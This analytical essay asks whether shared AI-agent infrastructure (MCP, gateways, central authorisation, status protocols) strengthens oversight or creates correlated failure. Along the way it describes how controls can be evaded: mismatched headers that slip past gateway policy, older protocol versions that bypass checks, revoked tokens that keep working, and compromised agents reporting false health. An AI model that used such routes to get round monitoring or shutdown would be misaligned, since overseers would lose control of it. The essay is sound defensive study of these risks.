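# Whether shared deployment infrastructure makes AI oversight easier or creates correlated failure

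## What AI deployments share, and what overseers need from it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools and services, rather than only answering in text. Besides a model, it needs a format for calling tools, credentials, a place to store logs, and machines to run on. A company can build all of this itself, but more and more companies use the same standards, software and services. These make up the shared deployment infrastructure of AI.

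Some people think shared infrastructure makes agents easier to control because overseers can log, monitor and stop many of them in the same way. Others think it makes control harder because a single fault, attacker or mistaken order can reach all of those agents at once. Both views can be right about the same piece of software, so we have to assess each part of the infrastructure separately.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as the systems and protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world. The paper compares it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which affect all drivers from outside, whereas driver training works on one driver at a time. The definition excludes systems that only keep an agent running, such as cloud computing. An analysis of failure has to include them, because a data centre that loses power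 stops the agents running in it, whatever protocol they use.

### One refund, layer by layer

Suppose an employee of a furniture shop asks the firm's office agent to find a customer's last order and refund a broken lamp. The application sends the request and a list of available tools to a model provider, the company that runs the model. The model returns a short structured text that names a tool (customer search) and its arguments, but never accesses the customer database directly.

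That tool call then goes through a gateway, a service that can log, check or refuse an organisation's outgoing model requests and tool calls. The shop might set it to allow small refunds and hold large ones for a manager.

The call also has to be in a form that the other end understands. Here that is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard by which AI applications call external tools and data sources. The sample call in the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) is an ordinary web request of a few lines. The headers give the protocol version, the kind of request and the tool's name, and the body holds the arguments and the name of the calling application. The July 2026 version put the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can route or refuse a call without reading the body.

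The tool server at the far end is a program that converts the standard call into a form the customer database or payment system accepts. Before it does so, an identity service has to establish which application is calling, for which employee, and with what permissions. The Model Context Protocol Blog reports that organisations can now grant access to tool servers centrally, through the identity provider that handles their staff logins. The search result goes back to the model, which returns a second call, for the refund itself, and that call follows the same route. A logging system collects entries from each stage throughout. If the entries share an identifier, they form a trace, a linked record of one request's path through every system it touches.

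Two more layers lie underneath. Developers rarely write their own code to handle the protocol. They install a software development kit (SDK), which is a package of ready-made code, along with many other libraries. All these programs run in a data centre, which often belongs to someone else.

Firms can share any of this in three degrees. They can follow the same written rules (a shared standard), run the same program (shared code), or rely on the same organisation to run the service (a shared operator). Several layers allow more than one degree:

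| Layer | Shared standard | Shared code | Shared operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | – | an open-weight model that each firm runs itself | a company that serves one model to many firms |
| Gateway | – | agentgateway | a vendor's hosted gateway |
| Protocol | MCP | – | – |
| Tool server | MCP | a server package that firms download | a company that hosts other firms' servers |
| Identity service | OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE | an open-source login server | Microsoft Entra Agent ID |
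| Logging system | OpenTelemetry | OpenTelemetry's collection software | a hosted log service |
| Software libraries | – | the MCP SDKs | the public registries that distribute packages |
| Data centre | – | – | a cloud provider |

Agentgateway is an open-source program for routing, policy and observability. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, includes it in the list of layers in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Two firms can each run a private copy of agentgateway and have no supplier in common. The identity entries come from *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which lists OAuth 2.1 and SPIFFE, two standards for proving who or what is calling, alongside platforms such as Microsoft's. OpenTelemetry, a general standard for logs and traces, predates MCP. MCP's maintainers are retiring its own logging feature, and the Agentic AI Foundation points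 developers to OpenTelemetry as one of the replacements.

### Why the degree of sharing matters

Two firms can both follow MCP without sharing a program or a supplier. One might write its tool server in Go and run it on its own machines, while the other uses Python and rents space from a cloud provider. An auditor can read both firms' calls in one format, and a bug in the Python SDK does not affect the firm that uses Go. But a mistake in MCP's rules can affect both. The rules have had at least one, which allowed an application to confuse one authorisation server with another. The July 2026 revision closes this hole by requiring applications to check which server issued a login code before they redeem it. Software in any language could have had the hole while following the earlier rules exactly.

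Now let both firms use the Python SDK, each on its own machines. A flaw in the SDK is a flaw in both, and an attack that works on one will probably work on the other. Still, neither firm stops when the other does, and each decides when to install a new release. The flaws are real enough. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which publishes monthly figures from the official registries, counted 87 security advisories in MCP's own code repositories between 1 January and 15 November 2026, 39 of them high or critical. (An advisory reports a weakness. It does not mean that anyone exploited it.)

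The protocol has ten official SDKs, each for a different programming language, but roughly nine in ten of the downloads that the project counts are of the TypeScript and Python SDKs. The guide found about 656 million downloads of these two in the 30 days to mid-November 2026. About a week later, *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by two of the protocol's lead maintainers, put the monthly total for five languages at a little over 700 million.

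Tool servers show a similar pattern. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* lists 78,140 servers as of 5 December 2026 and has install counts for 24,806 of them. Ten listings account for 64 million of the 99 million installs measured over 30 days, about 65%. The counts cover downloaded packages but not servers that a company hosts for others, so they are evidence only about shared code.

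The two firms would share an operator if they wrote all their own code but rented hosting from the same company. Manufact, one of the firms whose comments accompany the July 2026 release, hosts thousands of MCP servers in this way. An outage at the host would stop both firms at once, however different their programs were, and both would be exposed if an attacker took over the host's administrator account. But the host's staff could also see both firms' traffic and cut it off, which a written standard can't do.

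### The five functions of oversight

Oversight here means the ability to attribute, record, monitor and interrupt what AI systems do, and to shut the systems down. The overseer may be the deploying organization's security team, the model provider or a regulator, and each may want different things.

**Attribution** connects an action to the agent that took it and to a person or company that can answer for it. Chan and colleagues distinguish agent IDs, which identify one running instance of an agent, from identity binding, which ties the instance or its actions to a legal identity. With both in place, the payment company can tell that the refund came from the furniture shop's agent on behalf of a known employee. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what authority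 it acted.

**Recording** means keeping an account of what happened, including the search, the refund, the times and the arguments. **Monitoring** means having a person or program examine the records, or the live traffic, soon enough to act. Many organisations record without monitoring, and a log that nobody opens until after a loss still helps them work out what went wrong.

**Interruption** stops or holds one action while the agent keeps running, as when the refund waits for a manager. Chan and colleagues call systems that allow this "oversight layers." **Shutdown** ends the agent's operation. In practice, this has to include revoking the agent's credentials, since a copy with a valid login can keep working from another machine. A shutdown may cover one agent, one firm's agents, or every agent that uses a given model.

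All five depend heavily on things outside the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, places permissions, observability and control points in the protocols and in the "harness", the software that surrounds a model and runs its steps. That is a reason to have such infrastructure, but whether firms have to share it depends on the function. Chan and colleagues point out that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas oversight layers help even when few organisations adopt them. The furniture shop can hold its own refunds for approval with a gateway that no one else uses, but a payment company can't identify the shop's agent without some agreement on the format.

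### Failing together

Four terms for failure are easy to run together, and they describe different kinds of thing.

*Correlated failures* occur together more often than independent failures would. If A and B are the failures of two systems on a given day, they are positively correlated when P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Suppose the refund check at each of two shops fails on one day in a hundred. If the checks fail independently, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If instead a tenth of each shop's failures come from a shared cause that breaks both checks at once, such as a faulty library update, both will fail about once in 925 days. That is nearly eleven times as often, though each check is as reliable as before. The numbers are invented, but any shared cause of failure can have this effect, and a firm that looks only at its own failure rate will not notice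 it.

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several systems from one shared cause, such as that library update. This is the most obvious source of correlation, but failures with different causes can also be correlated. For example, if one gateway fails, its traffic may move to a second, which then collapses under the load.

A *single point of failure* is a part with no backup whose failure stops the whole system. A firm with one identity server has a single point of failure even if no other firm uses that server, though an outage would then affect only that firm. Backups remove the single point of failure but don't remove common causes of failure. For example, three gateways on three machines can all crash on the same malformed request if they run the same program.

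A *monoculture* is a population of systems that run the same software or model and so share its weaknesses. It doesn't need a central part. If a thousand firms each run a private copy of one SDK, those copies form a monoculture, and all of them can be working normally when someone finds the flaw. Shared code tends to produce monocultures, while a shared operator without a backup tends to be a single point of failure for all its customers at once.

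### How deployments converged

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 because every new data source needed its own connector (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate integrations. Under a common protocol, each application and each tool implements the rules once, for a total of 110 implementations. Anthropic published SDKs and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub on the same day, so developers could share code as well as the standard. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google DeepMind confirmed support in April.

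In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. At the time, the Model Context Protocol Blog reported over 97 million SDK downloads a month and 10,000 active servers. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its founding members, and it had 305 members by October 2026. The foundation looks after the standard but does not carry MCP traffic, and MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions.

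MCP has grown steeply since then. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count 5 billion SDK downloads, more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but use has risen too. MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times the January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The official registry listed 64,935 servers on 15 November 2026. That count is not comparable with the 10,000 servers the maintainers reported a year earlier, because the registry held only about 2,000 entries at the time.

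Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. It covers traffic between agents, while MCP covers traffic between an agent and its tools. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, so other agents, including those at other companies, can delegate tasks to it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol, though not all of them necessarily use it. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation that August.

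Convergence on standards is therefore well documented, and convergence on code is nearly as well documented. A single outage or order would have its widest effect on deployments that depend on the same operator, but none of these figures measures how many do. Wide adoption also doesn't show whether sharing is worth its drawbacks, since a firm can carry out some kinds of oversight alone. The question is for which layers and kinds of sharing the gain in oversight exceeds the loss from correlated failures.

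## The case that a common layer makes oversight easier

Most work on making AI agents safe changes the agents themselves. Developers train a model to follow instructions, filter its training data, or write a prompt that sets limits. Chan and colleagues think this work is useful but not enough. Nobody yet knows how to train a model that withstands every hostile input, so a shop with a well-trained agent still can't be sure that a malicious web page won't trick the agent into issuing a refund. Training also works on one agent at a time. It doesn't help a payment company identify who is responsible for an agent it deals with, and it has no effect on agents whose developers skipped it.

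They make the same point by comparison with traffic, where a traffic light also affects drivers who never took a lesson. But some road equipment depends on other equipment. A speed camera would be of little use if cars had no number plates.

### IDs, channels and oversight layers

An agent ID works like a number plate, and developers can attach other information to it, such as an auditor's certificates. Login tokens already do part of this job, but each token works with only one service, so it can't show that the agent behind a suspicious booking on one site also made a suspicious payment on another. It also can't link an agent to the sub-agents it starts, which matters because an agent could divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. With a common ID, an investigator could trace the parts to the original agent and block only that agent. But attackers can steal IDs, and a leaked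 log of an ID's activity would help them choose which agents to attack.

An agent channel separates agents' traffic with a service from everyone else's, for example through a dedicated interface or a reserved block of internet addresses. If a piece of text were spreading between agents by instructing each one to pass it on, a travel site with an agent channel could close that channel during the incident and keep taking bookings from people. Without one, the site would have to stay open to the agents or shut everybody out. Hospitals that separate their networks limit the damage from a break-in in a similar way.

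The channel helps only if agents use it, and an agent can bypass it by using the ordinary website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting agents to the channel with simpler pages and higher usage limits. They wrote in 2025, when agents still had trouble with websites made for people, and warned that the incentive would weaken as agents improved.

An oversight layer consists of a monitor that detects when an agent needs intervention and an interface through which someone can supply information or reject an action. Banks do something similar when they freeze a card after an unusual purchase. If a manager at a furniture shop approves a large refund, the record of that approval helps settle who was responsible if the refund was a mistake. Over time, the records show which agents' actions overseers reject most often, and an insurer could use that to set premiums.

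The strongest argument for sharing infrastructure comes from IDs and channels, because a firm can run an oversight layer on its own. But someone still has to connect each oversight layer to the agents it monitors, and a common format makes that less work, even within one company.

### Eighty connectors or eighteen

Suppose a large company has agents built with ten frameworks, the software packages developers use to assemble agents, and monitors them with eight tools. As with MCP, a shared format reduces the number of connectors needed. Connecting every framework directly to every tool takes 10 × 8 = 80 connectors, while connecting each framework and each tool to a shared format takes 10 + 8 = 18. An eleventh framework would add eight connectors without the shared format and one with it.

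With F frameworks and T tools, a standard reduces the number of connectors only when (F − 1)(T − 1) is greater than 1, because only then is F + T smaller than F × T. A company with one framework and one tool needs one connector without a standard and two with it, and a company with two of each needs four either way. The argument therefore applies to large fleets and to the industry as a whole, where framework developers can't know which tools their customers will use.

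Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) use this arithmetic in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* to argue for a standard way for agents to report their condition. Their version 0.1, from October 2026, is a proposal that no standards body has reviewed or endorsed. Agents send short messages to a status server, which dashboards and other programs can read. The messages show, for example, whether an agent is busy, waiting for approval, out of budget or in quarantine, but never include its prompts or answers. Much of the value is in the shared vocabulary, because a common dashboard is not much help if one team uses "degraded" to mean slow and another uses it to mean broken.

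The rule for missed heartbeats shows what a standard can add. When an agent registers, it declares an interval of between 1 and 300 seconds and must then send a message at least that often. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable and notifies everyone watching. In Gosmar and colleagues' example, a web-browsing agent with a ten-second interval sends its last message at 17:01:39, and the server marks it unreachable at 17:02:04. The factor of 2.5 allows for one lost message and some network delay, but it also means that an agent with the longest permitted interval could be down for twelve and a half minutes before anyone finds out.

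In ordinary logs, a missing entry may mean that nothing happened, that the agent crashed, or that the logging system kept only a sample. Under the heartbeat rule, silence means the same thing for every agent, whichever framework it uses, and the overseer doesn't need a crashed agent to report the failure.

Heartbeats alone won't reveal an agent that is stuck but still sending messages, so the proposal includes an optional counter that should rise as work proceeds. A compromised agent is harder to deal with because it can report good health indefinitely. The proposal therefore ranks the sources of information. An operator's decision overrides that of a guardrail (a program that screens agents' behaviour), and both override the agent's own report, so an agent in quarantine can't declare itself released. But the status server only records the quarantine. Another program, such as the one that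 assigns tasks, has to read the record and stop sending the agent work.

### What an overseer can see after July 2026

The Agent Status Protocol is a draft, but the Model Context Protocol is already widely used, and its 28 July 2026 revision added several oversight features to the standard.

The most important change concerns gateways. Under the previous rules, from November 2025, an application opened a session with a tool server, received a session ID, and sent that ID with every later call. The tool's name and arguments were in the body of the message, so a gateway had to parse every body to find them. In *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, Körbächer (2026) writes that this takes a lot of computation, breaks easily, and is impossible on most web firewalls. He gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten database queries a minute and block test machines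 from querying one region. In most of the cases he has seen, nobody wrote such limits, and the traffic went through uncontrolled.

The application must now copy the kind of operation into a header called Mcp-Method and, for a tool call, the tool's name into one called Mcp-Name. A tool's author can also mark individual arguments that applications must copy into headers. The gateway still has to decrypt the connection, since web encryption covers headers too, but then it only has to compare a few short fields, which ordinary web infrastructure has done for years.

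Take the furniture shop's refund again, for a lamp that cost €45, and suppose that the author of the refund tool has marked the amount, in cents, for copying. This is where an overseer would find each part of the call:

| Part of the call | November 2025 rules | July 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Session | header: a long ID that means nothing to the gateway | none |
| Operation | body only | header: `tools/call` |
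| Tool | body only | header: `issue_refund` |
| Amount | body only | header: `4500` |
| Calling application | opening handshake only | body of each call: `shop-office-agent` |
| Trace identifier | body, if present, with no fixed name | body, if present, under `traceparent` |

Before the revision, the headers in the gateway's log showed only that a request in some session had reached the tool server. Now they can show that the request was for a refund of €45. The shop can also use a rule on a single header to hold any refund above its approval limit for a manager to review.

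But putting the same information in two places allows fraud. A dishonest application could write "search" in the header and "issue_refund" in the body, so the gateway would let the request through as a search and the server would issue the refund. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers prevents this by requiring any server that processes the body to compare it with the header and reject the request if they differ. The same check stops an application from naming another customer in the header to get around a usage limit.

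This protection applies only to requests that follow the new rules. Körbächer warns that an application using the previous version could bypass the gateway's policy by sending headers that no server compares with the body. He advises gateways to refuse older versions or send them down a slower path that reads the body. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) goes further and treats the headers only as a coarse filter. The gateway can reject calls that are plainly forbidden, but the tool server still has to decide, for example, whether a particular caller may refund a particular order. All of this assumes that servers make the required comparison, which would have to be measured.

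The revision also standardizes the names of the trace fields. Several SDKs already passed trace information along with a call, but the standard didn't specify the field names. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers say that with agreed names, a trace can follow a tool call from the user's application through the SDK and the tool server to whatever the server calls next, and appear as one tree in any log system compatible with OpenTelemetry. The protocol's official change list, *Key Changes* (2026), describes the two headers as a requirement but the trace fields as documented conventions, so an overseer can't count on finding a trace in every call.

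McLuckie (2026) argues in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams* that these changes give a company one well-defined control point, since every call to a tool server is an agent acting on someone's behalf. The company can give agents narrower permissions than the people they represent, reject malformed calls at the gateway, and build a searchable trace of all calls from agents to tools.

Nwodo and Garg are more cautious about the last of these, because logging systems usually keep only a sample of traces, and only for a short time. They also want a permanent record of every request. It would identify the person, the agent and any program in between, and show who had delegated authority to whom. It would also include the tool, the arguments, the decision to allow or refuse the call, the rule behind that decision, the result, and the trace identifier, so that an investigator can match records from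 different services. They point out that a call the gateway blocks never reaches the tool server, so the most suspicious calls may leave no record unless the gateway logs its refusals. MCP makes this record easier to assemble, but companies have to build it themselves.

Another change standardizes how a tool server asks the user a question partway through a call. The server returns a result marked "input_required" with the question, such as whether to delete three files. The application asks the user and sends the call again with the answer. A server may only ask while it is handling a request, so every question traces back to something that a user or agent started. The database company Supabase said, in comments published with the release on the Model Context Protocol Blog, that this would let its tools ask for confirmation before running a query that deletes data. The tool's author still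 decides when to ask, and won't add a question for an action that they don't consider dangerous.

### Withdrawing one permission to cut off many tools

Under MCP's ordinary rules, each employee authorises each tool server separately. Someone who uses fifteen tool servers through two AI applications may have given thirty permissions. When that person leaves, the company has to find and cancel them all. The security team has no central record of those permissions.

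An optional addition to the protocol, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, moves these decisions to the identity service that already handles staff logins. It works as follows:

1. The employee logs in to the AI application through the company's identity service, and the application keeps the proof of login.
2. When the application needs a tool server, it sends this proof to the identity service and asks for a grant for that server.
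3. The identity service checks the company's policy, which may depend on the employee's role or group, and either refuses or issues the grant.
4. The application exchanges the grant for an access token at the tool server's own authorisation service.
5. The application calls the tool server with the token.

Every grant depends on the third step, so an administrator who withdraws the employee's access there stops the application from getting new tokens for any of the fifteen servers, with one change instead of thirty. The administrator can also withdraw a single tool server from the whole company if, for example, its supplier reports a break-in. Keeping all the decisions in one place gives auditors a single record to examine, but it also means that an outage of one service could affect every tool.

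The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* documentation describes revocation as immediate across all applications. This is true of new grants but not always of tokens already issued. Once an application has a token, it calls the tool server directly without going back to the identity service, so the token can keep working until it expires or the server checks it again. Körbächer points out that a server that caches the result of its last check for 60 seconds will accept a revoked token for up to 60 seconds. An agent can make many calls in that time.

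This tool is also imprecise, because the documented policies apply to employees, groups and tool servers rather than to individual agents. If an employee runs three agents in the same application and one misbehaves, withdrawing the employee's access stops all three. To stop only one, the identity service would need something like the agent IDs that Chan and colleagues propose.

InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the addition was now stable. The Model Context Protocol team named Okta as the first supported identity provider, and Anthropic's Claude products and the code editor Visual Studio Code as the supported applications. Seven suppliers of tool servers supported it, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear, with Slack and others to follow. That is very few compared with the tens of thousands of servers in the official registry. According to the Model Context Protocol group that coordinates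 adoption, the scheme has value only when the identity provider, the application and the server's authorisation service all work with one another, so its growth depends on all of them adopting it. For now, a company can cut off many tools with one change only if it has chosen tools that support the addition.

### Patterns that no single company can see

So far the benefits have gone to overseers within one organisation. A more ambitious argument is that a common layer would let someone see what happens across many organisations.

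Chan and colleagues point out that a company which deploys an agent often can't see the agent's effects. If its agent passes a malicious prompt to an agent run by another company, the first company sees only an ordinary outgoing message. Agents that people run on their own computers are even harder to oversee, because no provider or host can monitor them. In both cases, whoever dealt with the agent has the evidence of what it did.

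An agent could claim a €45 refund from each of 400 shops for a lamp that was never broken. Each shop would see one plausible claim, and the total loss would be €18,000. An investigator with all 400 records could see that one agent made all the claims, but only if the records used comparable fields and the agent carried the same ID from shop to shop. MCP's headers and trace fields and OpenTelemetry's format would help make the fields comparable. The ID would have to come from something like Chan and colleagues' proposal.

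The investigator also needs access to the records, which the technical standards do little to provide. A trace of an MCP call normally ends up in the company's own log system. Gosmar and colleagues' first version doesn't combine data from several status servers. Companies may not want to share reports that make their agents look unsafe, so Chan and colleagues mention confidential reporting like that used in aviation. They also note that the existing public collections of AI incidents don't commit any government or company to respond. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026), a survey of agent security, treats standard protocols as one of four pillars of a safe open network, along with the registration and discovery of agents, the vetting of resources, and governance.

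A common format is still worth having before anyone has settled those questions. If a regulator obtained logs from fifty companies in fifty formats, it would have to convert them to one format before it could compare them, and it could not recover any field that a company had never recorded.

### Scarce attention and interested sponsors

A gateway can hold a refund for a manager's approval, but the manager still has to review it. Chan and colleagues concede that people ignore warnings that are too frequent or hard to understand, and tend to trust automated systems without checking them. The volume of reviews could be very large, since Nwodo and Garg expect a single task to involve dozens of tool calls. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, a monitor flags 1% of them, and a person needs two minutes to review each flag. The reviews would take about 33 hours a day, which is full-time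 work for more than four people. A common layer could increase this workload by making flags easier to produce.

Supporters of a common layer can reply that most of these decisions don't need to reach a person. A cap on refunds or a ban on one region is a fixed rule that a gateway can apply to every call. Under the Agent Status Protocol, the program that hands out tasks can stop using an agent in quarantine without waiting for anyone to read a dashboard. For harder cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted automated system could take the human's place, and they expect that AI systems may eventually catch problems better than people do. They also note that capable monitors are expensive to run and that cheaper ones may miss more.

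This reply is convincing for rules that someone can write down in advance. A common layer helps there because one team's work on a rule protects every agent behind the gateway. When an action calls for judgement, an automated monitor eases the shortage of attention but raises doubts about the monitor itself. Checks also need to be fast. Nwodo and Garg warn that if they take more than a few milliseconds, teams will bypass them, typically by giving all their agents one powerful shared credential. That would make it impossible to tell which agent took an action or to stop one agent at a time.

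Another objection is that the companies behind a standard have their own interests. Chan and colleagues note that a business funded by advertising might prefer a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block advertisements. An AI company might also withhold controls that would limit profitable activity. Once most others use a standard, a firm that dislikes it can't easily leave, because it would lose contact with those who stay. MCP is already close to that position. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it the industry standard for connecting agents to applications.

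Central authorisation shows that a design can also serve its sponsor's interest. The original proposal came from Parecki, director of identity standards at Okta, which sells identity services. Okta then became the first supported provider. Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* predicts that identity providers like Okta will act as "the control plane" for AI in companies. This is not improper, and an identity service is a sensible place to manage permissions, but different authors might have centralised less.

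The usual answer is that without an open standard, each vendor would have complete control over its own private one. Any identity provider can implement the MCP addition, so a company could in principle switch providers and keep its tools, though only one provider supported it at launch. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with one another, all endorsed the July revision. Under its new rules, a feature must remain for at least twelve months after the maintainers mark it for removal, and a change to the core standard can't become final until the conformance tests cover it. These rules make it harder for one sponsor to quietly change the protocol in its own favour.

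Competitors are a good check on one another where their interests differ, but a weaker one where their interests align. They all sell to companies that deploy agents, and the July revision mostly contains what those customers want: simpler logins, limits on use, and traces for their own engineers. It gives regulators no way to obtain records, and gives a person dealing with an unfamiliar agent no way to find out who is responsible for it. It also lacks an agent ID that works across companies, which would mainly benefit the people and firms that deal with those customers' agents.

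## The case that a common layer makes failures correlated

With central authorisation, an administrator can cut an employee off from fifteen tool servers with one change. A mistaken change there, or a break-in at the identity service, would affect all fifteen. Critics of shared infrastructure think every layer that gives an overseer this kind of control carries the same risk. Security researchers had a similar argument about Microsoft Windows two decades ago, and much of it applies to AI agents.

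### The monoculture argument

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that most of the world's computers were open to the same viruses at the same time because most of them ran Windows. The seven authors were security specialists. Their publisher was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. The argument goes roughly like this:

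1. Computers that run the same software have the same flaws.
2. An attacker who can exploit a flaw on one of them can exploit it on all of them, without learning much about each target.
3. Spare computers don't help if they run the same software, because the attack reaches the spares too.
4. Society depends on these computers jointly, so losing all of them at once costs more than losing each of them separately.

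The recent evidence for the claim about exploits was the Nimda and Slammer worms, which had spread quickly among Windows machines because nearly all of them shared the same weaknesses. Nimda could get in through any of five weaknesses. A fix for the flaw behind Slammer had been out for six months when the worm appeared, but many users hadn't installed it.

Geer and colleagues accept that spares work well against random faults, but they recommend machines of different kinds against an attack that can reach every copy. AI agents can share flaws in the same way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that several agents built on one model can all get the same input wrong, and that their agreement can then look like confirmation.

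The claim about joint losses has the weakest support. Geer and colleagues write that risk in critical infrastructure grows "faster than linear", meaning faster than the number of computers. They estimate that this number, N, rises by 50% a year and that a network's value lies between N² and 2^N, which would make the value of communications rise between 2.3 and 2.8 times a year. Hostile communications would grow along with useful ones. The upper figure is mistaken because it comes from 2^1.5 = 2.8, but raising N by half multiplies 2^N by 2^(N/2), a sixteen-digit number for a network of 100 computers. The lower figure describes how much people communicate, not how much they lose when everything fails together.

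The report gives a better reason elsewhere. The size of a loss depends on what still works afterwards, and in a monoculture almost nothing does. How far this applies to AI depends on what the agents do and what people can use instead if the agents fail.

They proposed forbidding any operating system from running on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government, and making Microsoft publish its interfaces so that rival products could work with its own. So although they objected to shared code, they wanted more shared standards.

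### Faults, break-ins and orders

The 2003 argument was mainly about worms, but a shared layer can also spread failures that involve no attacker. Different defences work against a common fault, a common compromise and a common controller, so it helps to consider them separately.

A common fault is a mistake or breakdown that nobody intended, such as a bad library update or a power cut at a data centre. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, estimates that three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on, and that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. A fault can also occur while the service keeps running. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many users found the model sycophantic. Testing,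 gradual releases and a quick way to restore the previous version help against faults.

If firms share only code, an attacker can reuse one exploit but still has to attack each firm, whereas one break-in may be enough if they share an operator. A gateway is an especially valuable target because it can pool credentials. One that logs in to other services on a firm's behalf may hold the keys to the firm's model account, customer database and payment system. A hosted gateway that holds three keys for each of 400 shops has 1,200 keys. If every shop ran its own gateway, an attacker would have to break into all 400 to collect as many.

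Sharing also gives attackers more incentive. Suppose an exploit costs €200,000 to develop and earns €2,000 from each firm it works on. It is profitable only if more than 100 firms run the vulnerable software. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a mathematical study by two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, reaches a similar result for fleets of agents that share a model. If the cost of an attack is fixed and the attacker's gain is proportional to the size of the fleet, the risk common to the whole fleet rises as the fleet grows.

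*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents could themselves attack or capture the infrastructure that is supposed to verify them. It says capture has a basis in theory, but that nobody had yet observed it at scale.

A common controller is someone whose valid orders reach everybody. Those orders can cause correlated failures without a fault or a break-in. An operator might suspend the wrong group of customers, or a government might force the operator to cut off a country or hand over its logs. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives the example of a regulator that pulls a model from the market, which simultaneously affects every firm that deployed it. The regulator may well be right to do so. Patches and careful programming can't protect a firm from an order, so its only protection is to keep an alternative that the same person can't command.

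That makes this route the hardest to separate from the benefits of oversight. Stopping every agent on a layer at once requires a common controller, which works just as well for someone who is mistaken or under duress.

Firms that share a standard or code are exposed to common faults and reusable exploits, but they have a common controller only if their copies update themselves. Firms that share an operator are exposed to all three sources of correlated failure.

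### How much of the risk is shared

The nuclear industry has been estimating common-cause failures since the 1970s, because they can defeat the backups a plant relies on. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model of these failures in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen's reliability engineering lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries.

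The model divides a system's failures into two parts. If the system fails at a rate λ, a share β of the failures comes from causes that disable all the similar systems at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect this system alone:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

We can divide the probability p that a deployment fails on a given day in the same way. All n deployments fail if the common cause strikes, or if each of them happens to fail by itself on the same day, so

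P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

If ten deployments each fail one day in 100, and a tenth of those failures come from a common cause, then n = 10, p = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The common-cause term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other term is 0.009^10, or about 3 in 10^21, which is negligible. All ten therefore fail together about one day in 1,000. If their failures were fully independent, this would happen one day in 10^20.

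The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a day in both cases, so a regulator who tracked only the average would see no difference.

Adding deployments doesn't average out the risk they share. If 1,000 deployments each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day and fail independently, about ten fail each day, and the number rarely strays far from that. If a tenth of the failures instead come from a common cause that hits every deployment at once, about nine fail on an ordinary day, and all 1,000 fail on one day in 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this for agents built on one model. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and show that the shared model sets a minimum for it, however many agents there are. Separating the agents reduces the chance that problems spread between them but doesn't lower this minimum. Nagaraj and Lee's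 numbers are illustrative.

The same limit applies to backups. With β still at 0.1, a deployment and its backup both fail about one day in 925, like the two shops with the faulty library update. With a third copy, all three still fail together about one day in 1,000, and further copies add almost nothing. To make total failure much rarer, a firm has to reduce β or make the common cause rarer.

Rausand and Lundteigen list features that tie systems together, such as having the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. Engineers usually estimate β from a checklist of such features. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives between 0.5% and 5% for the part of a safety system that makes decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. An older checklist by Humphreys gives up to 30% for a system that scores worst on every item. It gives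 more weight to procedures than to similarity of design, so two firms with different gateways could still have a fairly high β if one contractor configured both from the same manual.

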